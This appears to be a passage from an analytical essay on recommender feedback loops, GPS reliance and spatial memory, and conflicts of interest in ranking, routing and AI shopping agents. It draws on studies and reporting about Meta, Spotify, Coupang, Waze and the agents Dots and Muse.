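Minority tastes can also disappear from recommendations simply because the software is unsure what people like. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) models a recommender designed only to please each user. Suppose 20 of 100 listeners prefer jazz and 80 prefer pop, and the system identifies each person's taste correctly 70 per cent of the time. It will label 14 jazz lovers and 24 pop lovers as jazz fans. Most people with that label prefer pop, so the best policy is to play pop to everyone.

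With more accurate readings, the system plays jazz again, sometimes to more people than prefer it. If the readings are 90 per cent accurate, the system labels 18 of the 20 jazz lovers and 8 pop lovers as jazz lovers, so it plays jazz to 26 people. Haupt shows that, depending on the kind of error, the minority's music could go to anywhere from nobody to twice as many people as prefer it. He also claims that this share can never exceed the minority's true size when errors are equally likely in both groups, but this example, with a 10 per cent error rate in each group, is a counterexample.

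### A sleep campaign that kept people up

The best field evidence on feedback loops comes from a campaign that seems to have backfired. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied one of China's largest short-video apps. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded clips telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, the app raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 am for a random tenth of users. The boost stopped once a user had received one clip, so it directly affected at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user received in a day.

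The researchers compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, the first group spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app between 1 and 5 am, and 2.18 per cent more time overall. Their total use remained about 0.8 to 1 per cent higher for the next six weeks. After that, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in total use, but late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week.

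Luo and colleagues think the recommender had previously shown some people too little celebrity content for them to discover that they liked it. The woman who would have loved a series on beekeeping, but never came across it, had the same problem. In their explanation, the campaign briefly made the software show people clips it would normally have left out. When they watched the clips, their viewing gave the software new data about their interests, which changed what it showed them afterwards.

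Changes to people's feeds support this explanation. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations given to games was 3.9 per cent larger than in the comparison group, and the share given to books was 2.4 per cent smaller. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign generally gained the most. Time spent on live broadcasts, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same. If people had simply grown fonder of the app, they might have watched more live broadcasts too.

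Celebrity entertainment itself, however, gained only 0.6 per cent in share after the campaign, far less than games. As the researchers expected, the estimated changes were largest among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between groups were too small to be statistically clear.

The effect is also surprisingly large for one clip of under 30 seconds, even with help from the recommender. In the campaign group, 18.5 per cent of people received a reminder clip, compared with 2.3 per cent of the others. If the clips caused the whole difference in late-night use between the groups, people who received one because of the campaign increased their late-night use by an average of 93 per cent that week.

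Habit could explain some of the lasting effect. In the experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, people who were paid to use social media less continued to use it less after the payments stopped. Similarly, someone who stays up late on social media for a week could keep using it more afterward. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would lead people to repeat old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix of videos they watch, but people can also form habits around things they have just discovered.

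The campaign clearly changed what people were offered and what they watched, and both changes continued after it ended. It is less clear whether anyone's taste changed. According to the researchers, the software found tastes that people already had, and viewers did become more likely to watch what it recommended. But the study did not measure whether they were happier or better rested.

### Why logs cannot easily show a change in taste

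It might seem possible to detect changes in taste by following one person's purchases for several years, but such records mix her taste with what the shop showed her. In simple form:

$$\text{items chosen} = \text{items shown} \times \text{share chosen when shown}$$

Suppose a bookshop shows a man 80 crime novels and 20 romances one year, and 50 of each the next. In both years, he buys a tenth of the books he is shown in each genre.

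| | Crime novels shown | Romances shown | Crime novels bought | Romances bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Second year | 50 | 50 | 5 | 5 |

Romance has risen from 20 to 50 per cent of his purchases, although he responds to each kind of book exactly as before. A researcher with only the sales records could easily conclude that his taste had changed.

Records of what the shop displayed would solve only this part of the problem. If the man began buying a fifth of the romances he saw, he might have come to like romance more, or the shop might have become better at picking romances for him. In the sleep campaign, people became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to better matching.

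Ratings seem closer to taste because people give them after reading or watching something. But people rate only what they chose to try, and a recommender influences that choice. If the site also shows predicted ratings, people may rate closer to the prediction. A study of book ratings on a shop like Amazon could therefore find that customers' ratings had become more alike or more predictable even though nobody's taste had changed.

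Asking people about things they have not yet tried helps separate some of these explanations. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) records what users expect of films they have not seen, which ordinary viewing logs leave out. If a woman expected to hate westerns, watched one because it was recommended and then expected to enjoy the next, her beliefs about westerns have changed. But she may have discovered a taste she already had.

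A convincing test would randomly assign people to receive different recommendations for several months and then switch the recommendations off. Everyone would then choose from the same wide menu, with no predicted scores or popularity counts and with enough information to judge unfamiliar items fairly. If the groups still chose differently months later, the recommendations probably did more than change what people saw. Even then, researchers would need to let each group try what the others had been recommended, because someone who has never heard folk music may skip it without having come to dislike it.

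## Does following a navigation app weaken a person's own sense of direction?

Following a navigation app may weaken a driver's sense of direction without changing her tastes or opinions. After five years, she may want to visit all the same places but be less able to reach them without the app, even if it worked perfectly on every trip.

In studies of this question, "GPS" usually means any app or device that gives directions, rather than the satellite system that locates a phone or car.

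### Mental maps and learned turns

People find their way by two main methods, as Dahmani and Bohbot explain in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020). They can learn where landmarks lie in relation to one another and build a mental map, or they can learn a series of moves, such as turning left at the bakery and right at the church. A driver needs a mental map to work out a detour when a road is closed, but learned turns let her follow a familiar route without thinking about it.

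Mental maps depend on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that also supports memory for events, while learned turns depend on the caudate nucleus, which is involved in habits. Damage to either region impairs the method that depends on it but not the other.

Following an app's directions is much like following a memorized series of turns, so people who always do it may get little practice at making mental maps. In one brain-scanning experiment that Dahmani and Bohbot cite, people who were told where to turn in a simulated journey showed less activity in the hippocampus than people who chose their own way. This lower activity during the journey doesn't show that the hippocampus works less well afterwards.

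### The Montreal drivers

Dahmani and Bohbot looked for a lasting effect in 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. They estimated each person's lifetime hours of GPS use, and asked participants how often they relied on GPS and how dependent on it they felt. Everyone then explored two virtual mazes without a navigation aid.

In one maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform, with mountains, pyramids and other landmarks in the distance. People saw the paths in neighbouring pairs and learned which path in each pair hid an object. Someone might remember that the object was slightly to the right of the pyramids, or only that she should go left when she saw the pyramids. The researchers then paired each path with its neighbour on the other side, without moving the objects. A path that had been on the left of its pair was now on the right, so people who had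 learned only "go left" chose the wrong path.

The other maze had eight paths. People collected objects from four of them, then had to find the rest without going back down the same paths. Afterwards they drew a map of the maze and explained how they had solved it.

People with more lifetime hours of GPS use relied less on mental maps, drew poorer maps and noticed fewer landmarks. The links were weak, with correlations between −0.20 and −0.26, so GPS experience accounted for about 4 to 7 per cent of the differences between people. Heavy users learned where objects were as quickly as other people.

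The researchers compared three measures of GPS habits with 11 measures of performance. Nine of the 33 correlations were statistically significant, and all nine linked heavier use or dependence to worse performance. Chance alone would typically produce one or two, so the pattern is probably real, although many of the measures overlap.

About three years later, 13 of the 50 came back for a second test. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime tended to improve less or decline more than the others. Hours of GPS use correlated at −0.68 with the change in scores on the last trial of the 12-path maze, and at −0.52 with the change in map drawing. Dahmani and Bohbot conclude that GPS use probably caused a decline, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few people.

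The follow-up improves on the original comparison because it measures each person against their own earlier performance. Someone who had always navigated poorly and used GPS would not, for that reason alone, produce this result. But something else could have changed between the tests. For example, a driver who took a stressful job across town might have used GPS more and also been too tired to concentrate at the second test. The correlations would also look the same if nobody had got worse and heavy GPS users had improved less on a test everyone had taken before.

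With only 13 people, the estimates are also very imprecise. The confidence interval for the −0.68 runs from −0.91 to −0.10, so the link could be anywhere from very strong to slight. The researchers had not planned a follow-up, and most of the original group had moved away or could not be reached.

### Do people with a poor sense of direction just use GPS more?

Another possible explanation is that people use navigation apps because they already get lost easily. Dahmani and Bohbot thought this unlikely, because people who had used GPS for more hours did not rate their sense of direction any lower (a correlation of 0.07). People who used GPS more between the tests also did not report that their sense of direction had got worse.

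This defence is weak because, in the same study, people's ratings of their own sense of direction tracked their ability poorly. The ratings did not predict how well people did in the eight-path maze, and people with higher ratings did worse on the last trial of the other maze. The ratings therefore cannot rule out the possibility that less able people used GPS more. In the follow-up, the confidence interval for the link between GPS use and changes in self-rating ran from −0.92 to 0.98, which is compatible with almost any relationship.

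Other studies give the rival explanation more support. In *How is GPS used?*, Topete, He and colleagues (2024) surveyed 249 people, nearly all young students. Those who felt more dependent on GPS rated their sense of direction much lower (−0.56) and were more anxious about finding their way. Of the 249, 61 also took part in person, following set routes round a virtual campus, then pointing towards its buildings and placing them on a map. Those more dependent on GPS did worse (−0.34).

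The link between performance and using turn-by-turn directions was weaker, at −0.23, and not statistically significant. If following directions wore the skill away, one might expect the people who did it most to perform worst. However, the sample was too small to show that the two figures really differ. Topete and colleagues say their results cannot establish which way the causation runs, and that it could run both ways. For example, an anxious driver may turn to the app, get less practice and become more anxious.

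They also found that people use these apps selectively. The most common use was checking traffic and arrival times, and people used every function less in places they knew well. A commuter who checks for crashes and then chooses her own route still practices finding her way.

Among older drivers, GPS use seems to be linked more to low confidence than to poor ability. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues, 2025) studied 895 drivers aged 65 and over. Frequent GPS users rated their own orientation lower but did no worse on tests of orientation and memory. These drivers learned to find their way long before navigation apps existed, so the result may not hold for people who have had the apps since they started driving.

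### What people learn on a guided trip

Experiments can avoid the problem of who chooses to use GPS, but most of them test only whether people learn less about a place when they follow directions through it, not whether their general sense of direction weakens. Someone could learn nothing about one town because she was following an app and still be able to learn another town without one.

Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies of both kinds. In the pooled results, people who used GPS more tended to know their surroundings slightly less well (a correlation of −0.18) and to rate their own sense of direction lower (−0.25). GPS use had no clear link with how well people got to their destinations. The reviewers rated about 69 per cent of the studies at moderate or high risk of bias.

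Six experiments compared how well people learned a place when using GPS with how well others learned it using maps, other help or nothing. The GPS group learned less in two experiments and more in two, and the other two found no difference. The two favourable results are weaker than they sound, because in one experiment people could still use the GPS during the test, and in the other the GPS group drew more paths on their maps but did no better on landmarks.

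People who follow directions may learn less about a building's layout. In a more recent study, *Augmented Reality Indoor Wayfinding in Hospital Environments* (2026), visitors with paper maps generally sketched the layout in more detail afterwards, while those who had followed directions overlaid on a view of the corridors tended to draw a sequence of turns. In a virtual reality experiment, *Actionable Guidance Outperforms Map and Compass Cues in Demanding Immersive VR Wayfinding* (2026), one participant "just followed the Minimap instead of trying to remember where the paintings were."

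An experiment by Fajnerová and colleagues, which Miola and colleagues describe, comes closer to testing the skill. People wore smart glasses with GPS directions for about three hours a week for three months, and afterwards navigated about as well as a group that had gone without. The reviewers rated the experiment's risk of bias as high, and three months is short compared with years of driving, but the result does not support a rapid loss of skill.

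There is fairly good evidence that people often learn less about a route when an app guides them along it. The evidence that years of following an app weakens their ability to learn new places is suggestive at best, and it relies heavily on data from 13 people in Montreal.

### Apps that leave some of the work to the user

A navigation app doesn't have to give every turn. In *Rethinking GPS navigation*, Clemenson, Maselli and colleagues (2021) tested an app that plays a sound through headphones that seems to come from the direction of the destination. Walkers have to choose their own paths toward it.

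Researchers sent 53 people around Microsoft's campus to find five places. Some were interns who had arrived within the past three weeks, and the rest had worked there for at least six months. Within each group, the researchers randomly gave people either a guiding sound or spoken turn-by-turn directions. Everyone then had to point towards the five places and mark them on a blank map.

| Average error afterwards | Newcomers, directions | Newcomers, sound | Staff, directions | Staff, sound |
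|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing from the start | 37° | 17° | 21° | 22° |
| Pointing from a new spot | 51° | 34° | 35° | 31° |
| Marking places on a map | 178 m | 86 m | 108 m | 88 m |

Newcomers who followed the sound came to know the campus about as well as the staff did, and they walked no farther than those who followed directions. The staff gained little, presumably because they already had a mental map.

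The groups were small, and Microsoft was testing its own app. Drivers may also find it harder than walkers to choose their own turns, since a wrong one can put them on a motorway. But the experiment suggests that people learn less because of the kind of help they get rather than help itself.

Gentler changes can keep the directions and add information that helps people learn the area. *Modified Navigation Instructions for Spatial Navigation Assistance Systems* reports that when the instructions were changed, people picked up spatial knowledge without trying. It also notes that maps with north always at the top help people learn an area better, while maps that turn with the car make the next decision easier.

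*LandmarkLens* (Li, Sechayk and colleagues, 2026) added circles around useful landmarks to turn-by-turn directions in a virtual Tokyo. The researchers had found that people with a good sense of direction mention features such as permanent signs, while poor navigators remember things such as posters and parked bicycles. Eight people with a poor sense of direction each took one route with the circles and one without. Excluding one person with unusual results, participants correctly recognised 79 per cent of scenes with the circles and 65 per cent without. They were no better at remembering which way they had turned.

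Most people stopped to look at every circle, which made the trip about 60 per cent longer. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from spending more time there. The person left out said she had been clearing circles without paying attention to where she was going.

People can also practise the skill directly. In *Newly trained navigation and verbal memory skills in humans*, 27 people spent ten two-hour sessions finding their way round a large virtual city. All learned the first two districts and how they fitted together, and 19 reached the fourth. The training changed brain networks involved in the task but not the brain's structure. This is a reason for caution about claims that GPS shrinks the hippocampus, and Dahmani and Bohbot did not scan that region. *Virtual Reality-Based Orienteering Training Improves Spatial Memory in College Students* reports that students who had trouble finding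 their way improved, though on laboratory tasks rather than in the street.

### When losing a skill is a loss of autonomy

People often lose skills without becoming less free. Few drivers can steer by the stars or shoe a horse, yet hardly any feel that someone else is running their lives. Losing a sense of direction may be different, depending on what a person can still do without it.

Suppose a woman has followed an app to her sister's house for years and couldn't draw the route. She has lost very little if she could learn it in two or three trips whenever she wanted to. The Montreal results are fairly reassuring about this, since heavy GPS users learned the mazes as quickly as light users, even if they used a different method.

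A poor sense of direction might delay someone by ten minutes in a city with plenty of petrol stations, but a man whose signal fails on a mountain road at night can't act on his own decision about where to go. Dahmani and Bohbot describe the risk in the Canadian Arctic, where Inuit travellers traditionally find their way by wind, snowdrifts and stars. A GPS device gives the most direct route, which may cross dangerous ground, and relying on it too heavily can be fatal if it breaks. Clemenson and colleagues report that serious accidents and deaths rose as younger hunters came to depend on GPS.

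It also matters whether the man knew what he was giving up. Cass Sunstein defends delegation on the assumption that people can weigh its drawbacks, but a skill that fades over several years is easy to overlook. If he didn't notice it fading, he never had the chance to decide whether to accept the loss gladly or to keep a map in the car and drive home without the app on Sundays.

For some people, a navigation app adds more freedom than it takes away. Suppose a widow stopped visiting friends in other towns because she was afraid of getting lost, and now visits them every month using an app. Her sense of direction may be getting worse, but she is doing more of what she wants. Morrissey and colleagues found that, among older drivers who did poorly on an orientation test, those who used GPS drove about 6,400 miles a year, compared with 5,000 for those who didn't. But the GPS users did not drive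 over a significantly wider area, and people who drive more may have more reason to use GPS. The researchers also cite earlier work in which GPS made older people more willing to travel to unfamiliar places.

The app has not made the widow less autonomous than she was when she stayed at home. She depends on it much as other people depend on their glasses, and the sensible response is to carry a spare. Some people who enjoy finding their own way do lose something, but it is more a loss of pleasure than of autonomy.

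Dependence on a navigation app also gives its maker more power over the driver. A driver with a rough mental map of the area will notice if the app suggests a strange route, and can question or ignore it. A driver without one has to trust the route. She can compare it with a second app's, but that helps only if the second app's maker has no reason to send her the same way.

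## Whose interests the systems serve when interests conflict

The maker of a navigation app usually has every reason to put drivers' interests first, because an app that gets people home quickly keeps its customers. Trusting the maker becomes risky when somebody else would gain from a different route. Several groups have a stake in what these systems choose:

- Users want something worth watching, a good kettle or a quick way home.
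- The company wants revenue and growth, and its owner may want attention or influence as well.
- Advertisers want to reach likely buyers, whether or not those people want to hear from them.
- Creators and sellers want a place near the top, which only a few of them can have.
- People outside the service, such as the residents of a street on a popular route, want to be left in peace.

An owner's wishes can differ even from the company's. In February 2023, Schiffer and Newton reported in Platformer that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the ranking scores of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000 after one about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than President Biden's. Musk called the article bogus. Most documented conflicts, however, are about money.

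### How revenue affects ranking

| Source of revenue | What the company gains by ranking higher |
|---|---|
| Advertising | Posts that keep people in the app, where they see more ads |
| Subscriptions | Items that stop people cancelling, especially if they are cheap to supply |
| Commission on sales | Items that are likely to sell and carry a large fee |
| Paid placement | Whatever a seller or creator has paid to promote |
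| The company's own goods | Its own brand, if the profit margin is larger |

Meta earned $63.1 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Its total revenue was $64.60 billion (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*), so advertising made up about 98 per cent. Its users pay almost nothing, so Meta earns more from them mainly by showing them more ads or by charging advertisers more for each one.

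A shop's conflict is easier to calculate. Suppose an online shop can put one of two kettles at the top of the page, and expects to earn:

$$\text{chance of a sale} \times \text{price} \times \text{share the shop keeps}$$

Suppose an online shop takes a 15 per cent commission on an outside seller's £30 kettle, and 10 in 100 customers who see the kettle would buy it. The shop earns an average of 45p each time it shows that kettle. Its own kettle sells for £25, of which 30 per cent is profit, and 8 in 100 would buy it, so the shop earns 60p per showing. Ranking by earnings would therefore put the shop's own kettle first, even though customers are more likely to buy the other one. The shop's kettle would stay first unless fewer than 6 in 100 customers would buy it.

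The shop also has to keep its customers, so it can't favour itself too much. But a customer who buys a slightly worse kettle will probably never know, so a company has the most freedom to favour itself when the differences are small.

### Facebook's points for comments and anger

In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to bring friends and family closer together, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, later disclosed internal documents, which Hagey and Horwitz reported on in The Wall Street Journal in September 2021. The documents show that staff were also concerned that people had been commenting and posting less.

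Facebook's new formula gave a post 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment. Weights like these favour posts that people reply to over posts they only enjoy. Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it did well under the new system. One Polish party's staff estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Several European parties told Facebook they disliked the change but felt they had to follow it.

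Facebook staff proposed dropping the part of the ranking formula that favoured posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. The company did this for posts about politics and health. According to an employee's notes of a 2020 meeting, Zuckerberg was unwilling to make the change for all posts if it would materially reduce the interactions the company was trying to increase.

The fear of losing engagement was not always justified. Merrill and Oremus reported in The Washington Post in October 2021 that Facebook's data scientists had found misinformation and toxic content unusually common in posts that drew the angry emoji. The company cut the emoji's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before. Similarly, in the experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, moving hostile posts down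 the feed had no significant effect on use.

Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, and that any ranking system gives some people a chance to exploit it. The first point is fair, and the experiments on political opinions give it some support, but it concerns the feed's effect on society. The documents are better evidence of how the company made decisions. Its staff identified a harm and a remedy, and the company would accept the remedy only if it didn't reduce engagement too much.

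### What court cases have revealed about Meta

More internal records came out in November 2025, when school districts and others suing social media companies in a California federal court filed a brief quoting Meta's documents. Horwitz reported for Reuters that in 2020 Meta had worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the result, and the plaintiffs accused it of burying evidence. Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed.

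That could be true. People who give up Facebook for a study know they have done so, and some will report feeling better because they expect to. A company that doubted the result for this reason could still have published it and explained the doubt, or run a better study.

According to the same brief, Meta's researchers had recommended making teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default, which would have protected them from approaches by strange adults. The brief says that by 2020 the growth team had estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year as a result. Meta began moving existing teenage accounts to private settings in 2024. It says the plaintiffs quoted selectively and ignored years of work on safety. Readers have some reason for caution, since lawyers picked these passages to win a case. Veiga reports that Meta has since settled with 48 states for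 $18 billion.

In the same month, Horwitz reported for Reuters on other internal documents, in which Meta estimated in late 2024 that about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta's software banned advertisers only when it calculated at least a 95 per cent chance of fraud. Below that level, Meta charged suspected fraudsters more for their ads, which was meant to deter them but also brought in money from those who kept advertising. People who clicked on scam ads were likely to be shown more of them, and this feedback loop made things worse for the most vulnerable users.

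Meta said that the 10 per cent figure was rough and too broad because it included many legitimate ads, and that the company fought fraud aggressively. Any threshold for blocking advertisers will block some honest businesses or let some fraudsters through. But a company that earns money from letting fraudsters through, and not from blocking honest businesses, is poorly placed to set the threshold alone.

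### Songs that earn less and play more

In November 2020, Spotify announced Discovery Mode, which lets musicians and record labels mark songs as priorities. Spotify's software then becomes more likely to play those songs in settings such as radio and autoplay, where the service chooses what comes next. Spotify charges no upfront fee but keeps 30 per cent of the recording royalties the songs earn in those settings.

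A musician who joins receives 70 per cent of the usual royalty on those plays, so they have to rise by 43 per cent (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43) before she earns more. She may accept less in the hope that new listeners will look for her other songs. But if every musician joined, the boosts would cancel out, and they would all be played about as often as before for 30 per cent less. Two members of the US Congress, Jerry Nadler and Hank Johnson, warned Spotify of this "race to the bottom" in 2021. Musicians would then stay in because everyone else did, like the students who stay on an app for the same reason.

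Spotify says the scheme helps artists with no marketing budget, guarantees nobody a place, and stops promoting songs that listeners don't take to. A Spotify help page also says that commercial considerations may influence recommendations, but listeners are unlikely to see that page when they play a song. The earlier example of a listener who gets jazz because it is cheap to license was invented, but Discovery Mode gives Spotify a similar reason to favor one of two songs he would like equally well. He loses little if the songs are equally good, but the musician who declined the discount loses a play.

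### Shops that compete with their own sellers

South Korea's competition regulator found in June 2024 that Coupang, the country's largest online shop, had placed at least 64,250 of its own products at the top of search results, above better-selling goods from outside sellers. It also found that Coupang had got more than 2,000 employees to write over 70,000 reviews of its own-brand goods, with an average of 4.8 stars. Reviews affect ranking because customers treat them as evidence of quality, and software trained on customers' clicks ranks well-reviewed products higher.

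Coupang replied that every retailer arranges its products, that its customers wanted the goods it featured, and that the employees' reviews were honest. It challenged the decision in court. The comparison with ordinary shops is partly fair, but a supermarket shopper can see the whole shelf and doesn't assume the products are ordered by popularity, as many people do with search rankings.

When several sellers offer the same product on Amazon, the company's software picks one for the "Buy Box", the panel with the button that most customers press. The European Commission reached a preliminary finding that the rules for picking it unduly favoured Amazon's own retail business and the sellers who paid for its delivery service. Amazon disputed this but agreed in December 2022 to treat all sellers equally, and to show a second offer when it differed enough from the first in price or delivery.

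### Paid places on a map

Businesses can pay Google for a prominent pin on Google Maps or a place at the top of its local search results, and Google labels these placements as sponsored. It tells businesses that "there's no way to request or pay for a better local ranking" in the ordinary results, which it ranks by relevance, distance and how well known a place is.

Google sells businesses a sponsored pin on the map, which doesn't change the route. The invented app that took money to send a hungry driver past a burger restaurant would be quite different, because he would see no label showing that the route was paid for. A sponsored pin is closer to a roadside billboard, but it can still mislead someone who searches for "pharmacy" at night and taps the first result when a closer pharmacy is listed lower down.

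### When the best route for each driver is bad for all of them

A map company with no advertisers would still face a conflict, because drivers get in one another's way. Suppose everyone in a town commutes by one of two roads. Road A is long and wide and always takes 60 minutes. Road B is short but narrow, and takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers using it. If *x* is that share, the average journey takes:

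$$(1-x)\times 60 + x \times 60x = 60(1 - x + x^2)\ \text{minutes}$$

Road B is faster than road A unless every driver is on it. An app that gives each driver her fastest route therefore sends everyone down road B, and the trip takes 60 minutes. The average is lowest when drivers split evenly between the roads. Those on road A then take 60 minutes and those on road B take 30, for an average of 45.

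The even split doesn't last if drivers can choose. With 100 drivers, 50 on each road, a woman who switches from A to B cuts her own journey from 60 minutes to 30.6, saving 29.4. But she adds 0.6 minutes to the journey of each of the 50 drivers already on B, who together lose 30 minutes. This loss is an externality, an effect of her decision on people who took no part in it. An app designed to shorten only her journey leaves it out.

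The example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. In *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002), Roughgarden and Tardos proved that if travel time on every road rises in a straight line with traffic, trips take at most a third longer on average when each driver takes the route that is fastest for them than they would under the best overall plan. Pigou's example reaches that limit, since 60 minutes is a third more than 45.

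An app could get the better result by sending each driver down the slow road every other day. Everyone would gain over a week, but on slow days each driver would do better by ignoring the app or using a rival's. A toll on road B worth 30 minutes of a driver's time would also work, since it would make the two roads equally attractive when traffic was evenly split. Normally only a public authority can charge a toll, so the company whose app fills the road may not be able to fix the problem.

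### What happens as more drivers follow an app

In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome to see what happens when many drivers follow a navigation service's advice. They built the trips from drivers' GPS records and requested routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. In each run, a randomly chosen share of the cars followed one service, and the rest took imperfect versions of the fastest route. They raised that share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

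| | Fall in number of road sections used, from no use of the service to full use | Share of emissions on major roads, from no use to full use |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | 18% → 36% |
| Milan | 4–7% | 10% → 26% |
| Rome | 10–14% | 26% → 34% |

As the share of drivers following a navigation service rose to about a quarter to a half, traffic spread over very slightly more roads. Beyond that share, traffic concentrated on fewer, mainly motorways and other major roads, which make up only about 6 per cent of the network. People who live beside those roads, including those who never drive, get more of the noise and fumes.

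The effect on carbon dioxide emissions depended on traffic. In light traffic, following a navigation service reduced emissions in Florence and Milan and slightly raised or lowered them in Rome. In heavy traffic, emissions fell at first as more drivers followed a service, but the benefit often levelled off or shrank. Google Maps and TomTom still cut emissions in Milan by 19 to 22 per cent when everyone used them. In Rome, where the services sent cars onto roads that were already full, widespread use of Google Maps eventually raised emissions by 2 per cent and of Bing Maps by 9 per cent. TomTom's fuel-saving routes followed the same pattern as its fast ones, because a route that saves fuel for one car may not do so once thousands take it.

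This helps explain why Google's own simulation in Salt Lake City showed savings. It rerouted only some of the cars, in light pandemic traffic. Cornacchia and colleagues also found the services most useful under these conditions.

Their comparison depends heavily on what it assumes about how drivers behave without an app. To imitate human error, the researchers multiplied the expected time on each stretch of road by a random number between 1 and 5 before choosing a route. Real commuters may know their city better than that. If so, they would already be crowding onto the good roads, and the apps would change less. The results held with upper limits of 3 and 7, but even a limit of 3 allows large errors. The services also supplied routes for typical traffic, so the simulation leaves out a live app's main function, sending drivers round a jam.

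### The town that closed its streets

Leonia, a New Jersey town of about 9,000 people, is near the George Washington Bridge into Manhattan. When the main approach to the bridge is jammed, the town's side streets can be quicker. Foderaro reported in The New York Times in December 2017 that navigation apps were sending so many commuters through Leonia that some residents could not get out of their driveways.

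The following month the town closed about 60 streets to non-residents during the morning and evening rush hours, with fines of $200. Waze said it worked with local governments and would change its map where a road's legal status had changed. Some local shopkeepers complained they were losing customers. Later in 2018 a state judge struck down the closures because the town had not obtained approval from New Jersey's transport department.

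Leonia's experience is compatible with the simulation, which had no sudden jams for drivers to escape. An app can crowd the main roads on an ordinary morning and the side streets when the main roads jam. It is harder to say who was in the right. Neither the commuters nor the apps' makers had any reason to consider the burden on residents, but the streets were public, and closing them would have pushed the same cars towards the next town.

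### Who pays for agents that shop

Personal AI agents take on more of the decision than a feed or a route planner does. A user tells the agent what she needs, and it searches, compares and pays. She may see a handful of products, or just the one it proposes to buy, so she has less chance than a shopper on a website to notice what the agent left out.

OpenAI's agents, called Dots, come with its paid plans, according to the company's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Subscribers in the US can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. Because subscribers pay for Dots, OpenAI has good reason to make the agents please them. But OpenAI also earns money from sellers. Its *Ads in ChatGPT* says that it shows ads on its Free and Go plans but not on Plus or Pro. The company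 says it chooses ads partly by what advertisers bid, labels them, and keeps them from influencing the chatbot's answers. These rules were written for chats and do not mention Dots.

Commissions can affect ranking even without ads. When OpenAI introduced checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on each sale and said the fee did not influence product results. The same announcement, *Buy it in ChatGPT*, listed whether a merchant had enabled the checkout among the factors used to rank sellers of the same product. OpenAI said this was for users' convenience, which is plausible, but the rule also favoured the sellers who paid. The company is now testing agents for sellers too. *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes "Sponsored Agents", which businesses pay for and users can talk to after clicking an ad.

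Meta's agent, Muse, is free for most uses. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta sells subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month to heavier users and says Muse contains no advertising. In October Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would also charge businesses a fee when Muse helped them complete a sale. *Meta's Muse AI*, by Sunny K S, reports that Muse is expensive to run and that Zuckerberg planned to start earning from it "somewhat sooner on this than our normal playbook". Muse's average purchase is just over $200, so if the fee were 5 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, Meta would earn about $10 when Muse picked a shop that paid the fee and nothing when it picked one that didn't.

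Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that its agent asks before buying anything and doesn't share conversations with the company's ad systems. By contrast, Meta has used conversations with its older Meta AI chatbot to help select ads since December 2025 (Roytburg, 2025). Constantin points out that the promise not to share Muse conversations is a policy Meta could change until it releases a version whose data it cannot read. Meta did not discuss seller fees or paid placement in its launch announcement.

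The most detailed account of how Muse chooses products comes from Profound, a firm that sells software for tracking how AI agents treat brands. Profound says it extracted Muse's shopping instructions in September. According to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants*, the instructions require Muse to first try to save the shopper money. It must also discard products priced far above or below the normal range, fill the top five places with products from well-known merchants, and by default visit no more than three shops on the open web. Shoppers can pay within the chat only for products in Meta's own catalogue.

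Some of these rules probably protect users, since a suspiciously cheap phone is often a fake. But they also hide new brands whose prices are low because they are unknown. None of the rules is an instruction to favour sellers who pay Meta. In a small test by Profound, Muse typically showed four products from the web and two from Meta's catalogue, although the catalogue had supplied about 95 per cent of the candidates. This is mild evidence that Muse does not favour Meta's own catalogue, at least before the fees begin. Profound has an interest in making brands worry about the subject, and it warns that Meta may have changed the instructions since.

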